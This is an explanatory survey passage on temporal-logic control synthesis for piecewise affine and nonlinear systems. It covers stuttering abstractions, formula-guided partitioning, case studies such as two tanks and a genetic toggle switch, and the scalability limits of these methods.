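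Tůmová, Yordanov and colleagues (2010), in *A Symbolic Approach to Controlling Piecewise Affine Systems*, introduced a test for such loops, which the 2012 article also uses. They call a group of inputs *stuttering* if it can lead back to the same region but any sequence of inputs from the group eventually drives every state out. If X is the region and U the group of inputs, the group is stuttering when it allows a loop and

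0 is not in (A − I)X + BU + c

where I is the identity matrix. This expression describes every displacement that the system can make in one step from X using inputs in U. If it contains zero, some state can stay exactly where it is under a constant input. If it doesn't, a hyperplane separates the set of displacements from zero, so every step makes at least some minimum progress in one fixed direction. The region is bounded, so the state must leave after finitely many steps. A program only has to check the vertices of X and U.

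The corridor's full group, 0 < u < 1, fails the test because its inputs can be arbitrarily close to zero. A robot that moves by 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 may never leave the region. Yordanov and colleagues also show how to cut such a group down to a stuttering part by keeping inputs that make progress in a chosen direction. In the corridor, keeping only inputs above 0.1 is enough.

The game algorithm then needs a different attractor. The automaton's state may change while the system stays in one region, so a loop in the abstraction can become a longer cycle in the product. The new attractor includes the states on such a cycle if every exit under the same stuttering input leads into the target set, because the opponent can delay the exit but cannot prevent it.

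The published versions treat the opponent's attractor differently. Yordanov and colleagues count a visit that the opponent can make only by entering one of these cycles, while Tůmová and colleagues and the later textbook by Belta and colleagues do not. Counting such visits is safer, because an opponent that cannot keep the system on a cycle forever may still be able to send it through an unwanted state each time it returns to the region.

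The test covers only loops at a single region. An abstraction can also contain longer cycles that the real system cannot follow, such as moving back and forth between two regions. Yordanov and colleagues leave these in because they are harder to compute and, in their view, rarely matter.

### Two tanks and a genetic switch

Yordanov and colleagues implemented the method in a free Matlab package called conPAS2 and tried it on two systems. The number of starting regions from which it found a controller depended heavily on the stuttering test:

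| Task | With the test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tanks: refill tank 2 whenever it is empty | all 49 regions except 49 | regions 29 to 48 |
| Genetic switch: settle in region 10 and avoid regions 17 to 20 | all 36 regions except 13 to 20 | region 10 |
| Genetic switch: oscillate between two states | all 36 regions except 1 to 4 and 33 to 36 | none |

In the two-tank system, the controller sets the flow of water into tank 1, up to half a litre per second. Water drains from tank 2, and a valve at a height of 0.2 metres connects the tanks. Sensors report only which 0.1-metre band each water level is in, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 regions. The formula is □(empty → ◇full), where "empty" means the level in tank 2 is below 0.1 metres and "full" means it is above 0.4 metres. Without the stuttering test, the method succeeded only from regions where tank 2 was already full.

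The failure in region 49 follows from the model's equations. Both tanks' levels there are between 0.6 and 0.7 metres, and from the top corner any inflow would push tank 1 above its limit of 0.7. Zero is therefore the only inflow that is safe for the whole region, which leaves no margin for error in the input.

The second system models a *genetic toggle switch*, in which two proteins each suppress the other's production. Without control, it settles with one protein at a high concentration and the other at a low one. The controller adjusts how fast each gene produces its protein.

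The first task has the form ◇□a ∧ □¬b, which the 2008 algorithm could not handle. It requires protein 1 to become and stay low and protein 2 to become and stay high, without the system ever passing through the intermediate concentrations in regions 17 to 20. Since the formula forbids those four regions, the method misses at most regions 13 to 16. Without the test, the method could not show that the system would ever enter region 10 from outside.

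The second task requires the system to keep switching which protein is high, without ever letting both be high or both be low. The eight excluded regions are exactly the ones the task forbids, so the method found a controller for every starting region where one could exist.

In a 36-region example with the same first task, Tůmová and colleagues took 30 seconds to build the abstraction and 1.5 minutes to compute the strategy on a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 computer. All the trajectories they simulated with noise in the inputs satisfied the formula.

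### What remains conservative and expensive

The algorithm that solves the finite game is complete, even with the stuttering test. The method misses controllers only because of the abstraction, which can contain spurious moves and cycles and leaves out small groups of inputs. Splitting regions would remove some spurious moves, but Yordanov and colleagues keep the partition fixed because they assume the sensors cannot distinguish states within a region.

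Building the abstraction can require checking every set of regions that an input might reach. With 36 regions, there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible sets for each starting region. The program considers only regions within reach, which usually leaves far fewer sets. The computation needed for operations on polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The strategy generally takes more computation. In the worst case, the size of a deterministic Rabin automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. The number of pairs can also grow exponentially. The case studies avoided the worst of this growth because each formula needed only one pair. For the first genetic switch task, the automaton had three states.

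Yordanov and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Remove useless inputs.** If one input can lead to regions 3 or 4 and another to regions 3, 4 or 5, the controller never needs the second. The program compares stuttering inputs separately, because their loops have a different meaning. In the textbook's version of the genetic switch, Belta and colleagues report that this cut 684 usable groups of inputs to 222, of which 109 were stuttering and only 42 were deterministic.
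- **Use symbolic algorithms.** These handle large sets of states at once instead of listing them one by one.
- **Restrict the formulas.** Yordanov and colleagues write that formulas with deterministic Büchi automata allow a translation with only a single exponential. Kloetzer and Belta are more cautious: they give a double exponential as the upper bound for this class and a single one for smaller fragments of LTL.

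## Can the formula guide the division of the state space, and how far do the methods scale?

The methods described so far fix the regions before they search for a controller, so they can't divide a region when no move works from every state in it. In their 2014 article, Aydin Gol and colleagues combine the division with the search. They start from the formula's automaton and split a region only when they have no controller that takes all of it to the goal. The model is a discrete-time linear system with limits on its state and input, and the formula must be co-safe.

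### From the automaton to polytopes

A finite prefix of a word is enough to show that the word satisfies a co-safe formula, so an automaton that reads finite words can represent the formula. Each transition is labeled with a condition on the predicates, such as "at the goal" or "safe but not yet at the goal". After the program separates any alternatives joined by "or", each label describes a polytope.

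Aydin Gol and colleagues then build a *dual automaton*, whose states are the transitions of the original automaton. An edge joins two of these states if one transition can directly follow the other. Each state of the dual automaton stands for a polytope, and each path to a final state gives a sequence of polytopes that satisfies the formula.

A label often doesn't specify the truth of some predicates, so one polytope can cover several regions that the 2008 partition would keep apart. The program deletes labels that describe an empty set. It also deletes an edge between two polytopes if the system can't get from the first to the second in one step. The double integrator task in the 2012 version by Aydin Gol and colleagues had 16 predicates, which allow 65,536 combinations of truth values, but the dual automaton started with only 72 states. This pruning removed 1,921 of its 2,452 edges.

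### Splitting at the beacon

An edge from polytope P to polytope P′ means only that some state in P can reach P′ in one step. The set of all such states is the *beacon* of the edge. If the automaton allows the system to remain in P for a while, the controller can first bring every state in P to the beacon without leaving P, and then take the last step to P′. Otherwise, the edge works only when the beacon is all of P.

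In the corridor example, the robot moves according to x(t+1) = x(t) + u, with u between −1 and 1, and its task is to reach the left region. The dual automaton needs only two polytopes, the goal from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 3. The beacon runs from 1 to 2 because the robot can move at most one unit per step.

The program looks for a controller for each edge and records the largest number of steps the controller might need. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest time from each polytope to a final one, which is infinite if no chain of working edges leads there. The program picks a polytope with an infinite time and an edge to one with a finite time, and cuts the first polytope in two along a side of the beacon. It prefers a cut that leaves room for a large ball in one of the parts, because this tends to give fewer and simpler pieces. It then tests the new edges and repeats the process.

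### Two ways to reach the beacon

Aydin Gol and colleagues give two methods for bringing a polytope's states to the beacon, both based on linear programming. *Vertex interpolation* uses a linear program to find, for each vertex, a sequence of N inputs that takes it to the beacon and keeps it inside the polytope on the way. N starts at 1 and increases until every vertex has a sequence or N reaches a set limit. Any other state in the polytope is a weighted average of the vertices, and its inputs are the same weighted average of the vertices' inputs, as in the 2008 method. Since the system is linear, the state's trajectory is also that weighted average of the vertex trajectories, so it too stays inside the polytope and ends in the beacon.

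In the corridor, N = 1 is enough. A robot at vertex 1 is already in the beacon and can use u = 0. A robot at vertex 3 uses u = −1 and moves to 2. A robot at 2, halfway between the vertices, uses u = −0.5 and moves to 1.5. The robot reaches the goal in one step from every state, so the program doesn't need to split anything.

The controller calculates the weights at the start of the sequence and keeps them until the end, so it doesn't correct for disturbances along the way, which the model assumes don't occur. It also has to measure the exact state, whereas the controllers of Yordanov and colleagues only need the region that contains it.

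The other method uses *contractive sets*. In the 2012 version, the program selects an equilibrium inside the beacon and searches for a feedback law that reduces the state's distance from it by a fixed factor at every step. Distance here is the size of the smallest scaled copy of the polytope, centred on the equilibrium, that contains the state. If the factor is 0.8 and a half-size copy fits inside the beacon, four steps are enough, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. The 2014 version no longer requires the chosen point to be an equilibrium.

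Contractive sets need only one linear program, and its number of constraints grows polynomially with the number of state variables. The number grows exponentially for vertex interpolation. But contractive sets are more conservative, so they can fail on polytopes where vertex interpolation succeeds.

### What the method guarantees

An engineer can stop the algorithm after any number of splits and still get a correct controller for the initial states found so far. The algorithm never splits a polytope that already has a finite time to the goal, so this set of initial states never shrinks.

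If the algorithm terminates by itself, it has found every initial state from which the system can satisfy the formula. At that point, no polytope with an infinite time has an edge to one with a finite time. A satisfying trajectory that started outside the computed set would have to make such a move, which the reachability test has ruled out. This completeness applies to the original system, whereas the earlier methods were complete only for the finite graph.

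However, the algorithm may never terminate. The sloping corridor can illustrate this, though the example is not from the papers. In discrete time, the robot's motion is x(t+1) = 1.4x(t) + u, with the same input limits. At 2.5, full power to the left exactly cancels the drift, so the robot can reach the left region from any position below 2.5. The first beacon ends at about 1.43, and the next cuts are at 1.73, 1.95, 2.11 and 2.22. The slices keep getting thinner, and the cuts approach 2.5 without reaching it. After five cuts, the engineer has a controller for every state up to 2.22. Aydin Gol and colleagues suggest stopping once the set of initial states is large enough.

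The method also works for piecewise affine systems, once the program has cut the polytopes so that a single affine rule applies in each. For full LTL, the authors only outline an extension, which they did not implement. It looks for a cycle through an accepting state of a Büchi automaton and then for the states that can reach this cycle. It is incomplete because it uses a single cycle and misses initial states that can only reach a different one.

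Aydin Gol and Belta (2012), in *Time-Constrained Temporal Logic Control of Multi-Affine Systems*, refine a partition for a different reason, which is to meet a deadline. Their continuous-time models may contain products of different state variables. They divide the state space into rectangles, bound the time needed to leave each one, and use random optimization to improve the partition. If the lowest speeds towards the exit are s₀ on the far side and s₁ on the exit side, a rectangle of length L takes at most

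L · ln(s₁/s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

For the earlier example dx/dt = x + 0.5, this is exactly the time of the slowest trajectory, which Habets and van Schuppen's bound overestimated.

### Integrators and a genetic switch

Aydin Gol and colleagues implemented the method in LanGuiCS, a free Matlab package, and ran three case studies on an iMac with a 2.8 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. The algorithm terminated in all three, so each set of initial states it found is the largest possible.

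| System | State variables | Way of reaching the beacon | Steps needed at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | vertex interpolation | 20 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none, after splitting | fewer than 10 |
| Toggle switch | 2 | vertex interpolation | 54 |
| Toggle switch | 2 | contractive sets | 175 |

A double integrator is an object whose acceleration the controller sets, so it has to start braking well before an obstacle. The task was to visit one of two regions and then a target while avoiding two obstacles. The computation took 89 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for the 2012 version.

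The order of the splits affects the result. In 2012, always splitting where the largest ball would fit reduced the number of iterations from 183 to 117, but it raised the time bound from 20 steps to 28.

In the triple integrator, the controller sets the rate at which the acceleration changes. The set of initial states covers 37% of the obstacle-free safe region. Because the algorithm terminated, no controller can complete the task from the other 63%. The paper describes this example as a worst case for its method. Neither controller could bring a whole polytope to a smaller beacon, so the program kept splitting until every polytope was itself a beacon. The 2012 version took about 5 hours and 4,790 iterations on this task.

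The toggle switch example uses the same piecewise affine model as Yordanov and colleagues, here with the task of reaching a target while avoiding one region. Both controllers succeeded from every safe state outside that region. The method based on contractive sets needed no splitting and took much less time to compute. Vertex interpolation, limited to five steps per move, needed 75 iterations but gave a much better time bound.

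Belta and his coauthors also compared LanGuiCS with other tools. They ran conPAS2 themselves, and it found no initial states for the double integrator and a smaller set than LanGuiCS for the toggle switch. They attribute the difference to their splitting procedure and to conPAS2's use of one constant input throughout a region. They also quote a time of 109 seconds reported by the developers of Pessoa, a tool that divides both states and inputs into grids. Pessoa solved a simpler double integrator problem, and Belta and his coauthors call the two methods difficult to compare.

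The standard approach starts from the target and repeatedly adds all states that can reach the current set in one step. For the triple integrator, this took 556 minutes. A predictive control function from an existing toolbox found 93% of the set in 11 minutes, but with a longer horizon it returned nothing within a day. Someone who can accept a slightly smaller set may therefore be better off with the existing tool on a simple task like this.

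### The 2017 book

The textbook by Belta and colleagues has 284 pages and twelve chapters in three parts. The first part introduces transition systems, automata and temporal logics, the second covers the analysis and control of finite transition systems, and the third extends these methods to discrete-time dynamical systems. The book treats a dynamical system as a transition system with infinitely many states, so it can use the same definitions for verification and control. It also covers parameter synthesis, finite bisimulations, the language-guided method and optimal control.

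According to a library catalogue summary, Belta and colleagues focus on linear and piecewise affine systems but also give general frameworks for other models. They consider only discrete time, which leaves out the facet controllers of the 2008 method.

The publisher quotes two favourable reviews. Lazaros Moysis, in zbMATH, praises the many examples and recommends the book to researchers and to young graduates who know the basics of formal methods and control theory. Martin Lange, in *Mathematical Reviews*, says it could serve as a textbook for an "advanced and specialised graduate course". Both reviewers expect more preparation than the publisher, which says readers don't need a background in either field.

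### Growth with dimension

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which is the most common objection to these methods. Ten slices along each axis give 100 cells for two variables and a million for six. In the 2012 case studies, the double integrator ended with 228 usable polytopes and the triple integrator with 3,612. The tasks were different, so these figures indicate the growth only roughly.

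*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) proves that some of this growth is unavoidable. It treats an abstraction as lossy compression, in which finitely many regions represent infinitely many trajectories. For a system with n state variables, the paper's lower bound on the average squared error is proportional to N^(−2/n), where N is the number of regions. Halving the typical error therefore multiplies the required number of regions by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two variables and 64 for six.

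The theorem applies to deterministic systems without inputs, and its measure of accuracy covers the whole state space. A controller for one task may not need such accuracy everywhere, so methods could use the formula to choose which regions to divide more finely.

Li, Sun and Liu (2021), in *A Specification-Guided Framework for Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Systems*, extend this idea to nonlinear systems. Their program bisects boxes in the state space only where the formula and the dynamics require it, down to a minimum width that ensures the program terminates. For formulas with deterministic Büchi automata, they prove that with a small enough minimum width the program finds a controller whenever one would still exist under small additional disturbances. On the sloping corridor, this would mean giving up a thin strip below 2.5 to guarantee that the program terminates.

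They compared their program with methods that build the whole abstraction first:

| System | State variables | Guided by the formula | Abstraction built first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 6.1 hours, 0.36 GB | 1.4 hours, 118 GB |
| Mobile robot visiting three areas repeatedly | 3 | 9.3 minutes, 0.33 GB | 12 seconds, 3 GB |
| Robot arm | 4 | 11.5 hours, 5.5 GB | needs over 750 GB |

The program mainly saves memory, because it doesn't store the transitions. The full abstraction for the jet engine had about 1.7 billion transitions. However, the program takes longer to run on the two smaller systems. Even for the arm, the authors had to replace the full equations of motion with two double integrators to finish in a tolerable time. They also state that the complexity of their method is still exponential in the number of state variables.

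*Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (Gao, Abate and colleagues, 2020) translates the formula directly into a tree of sets, without an abstraction or an automaton. Each set is computed by finding the states that can reach or remain in another set. The paper returns to the double integrator scenario of 2014, adds disturbances, and requires the system to stay in the target forever, which a co-safe formula cannot express. In another example, a vehicle discovers two broken-down cars on the road and extends its tree each time instead of starting again. Both examples have only two state variables and the paper gives no running times, so they show that the method handles more kinds of tasks but not that it handles larger systems.

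### Simpler models and unknown ones

Another way to reduce the computation is to build the abstraction for a simpler system. In *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems*, Das, Sawarkar and Jagtap (2025) do this for mechanical systems with a motor for every degree of freedom. They surround the system's position with a moving ball whose centre obeys dx/dt = u, the driftless model that Fainekos and colleagues used in 2005. An abstraction-based controller steers the centre, and a separate feedback law keeps the real system inside the ball. They shrink the goals and enlarge the obstacles to allow for the ball's radius.

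The abstraction covers positions but not velocities, which halves the number of dimensions. The feedback law also needs only bounds on the masses, forces and disturbances, which partly answers a second objection, that synthesis requires an exact model. In the pendulum example, the radius of 0.018 radians reduces the permitted range from ±0.2 to ±0.182. In a cluttered environment, the same margin could close off every path. The paper reports hardware experiments on an eight-dimensional system of several robots, twice as many dimensions as the arm of Li and colleagues, but the method relies on the special structure of these systems.

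Engineers can also learn the model from data. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that constructs a smaller model if the original has many dimensions, then builds a finite abstraction of it. Das and colleagues caution that learning approximate models often takes a lot of data and may work only for systems with few dimensions.

### Optimization and Belta's later work

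Optimization-based methods turn the formula into constraints or a cost and search for a suitable trajectory from the current state, without dividing the state space. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), gradient-based versions scale well to systems with many dimensions. They are sound but not complete, and they may need a good initial guess. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the task is impossible, whereas the termination of the language-guided algorithm does.

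*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses an abstraction to determine which inputs keep the probability of satisfying the formula above a chosen threshold. An online optimizer then picks a low-cost input from this set. If the optimizer fails, the controller can apply any permitted input and keep the guarantee.

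Belta has moved towards methods that don't partition the state space. Belta's *Publications* lists two books from 2023. One, with Wei Xiao and Christos Cassandras, is on control barrier functions, which keep a system safe by restricting its input at each moment. The other, with Max Cohen, is on adaptive and learning-based control. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Belta co-wrote, applies a neural network with built-in barrier functions to temporal logic tasks.
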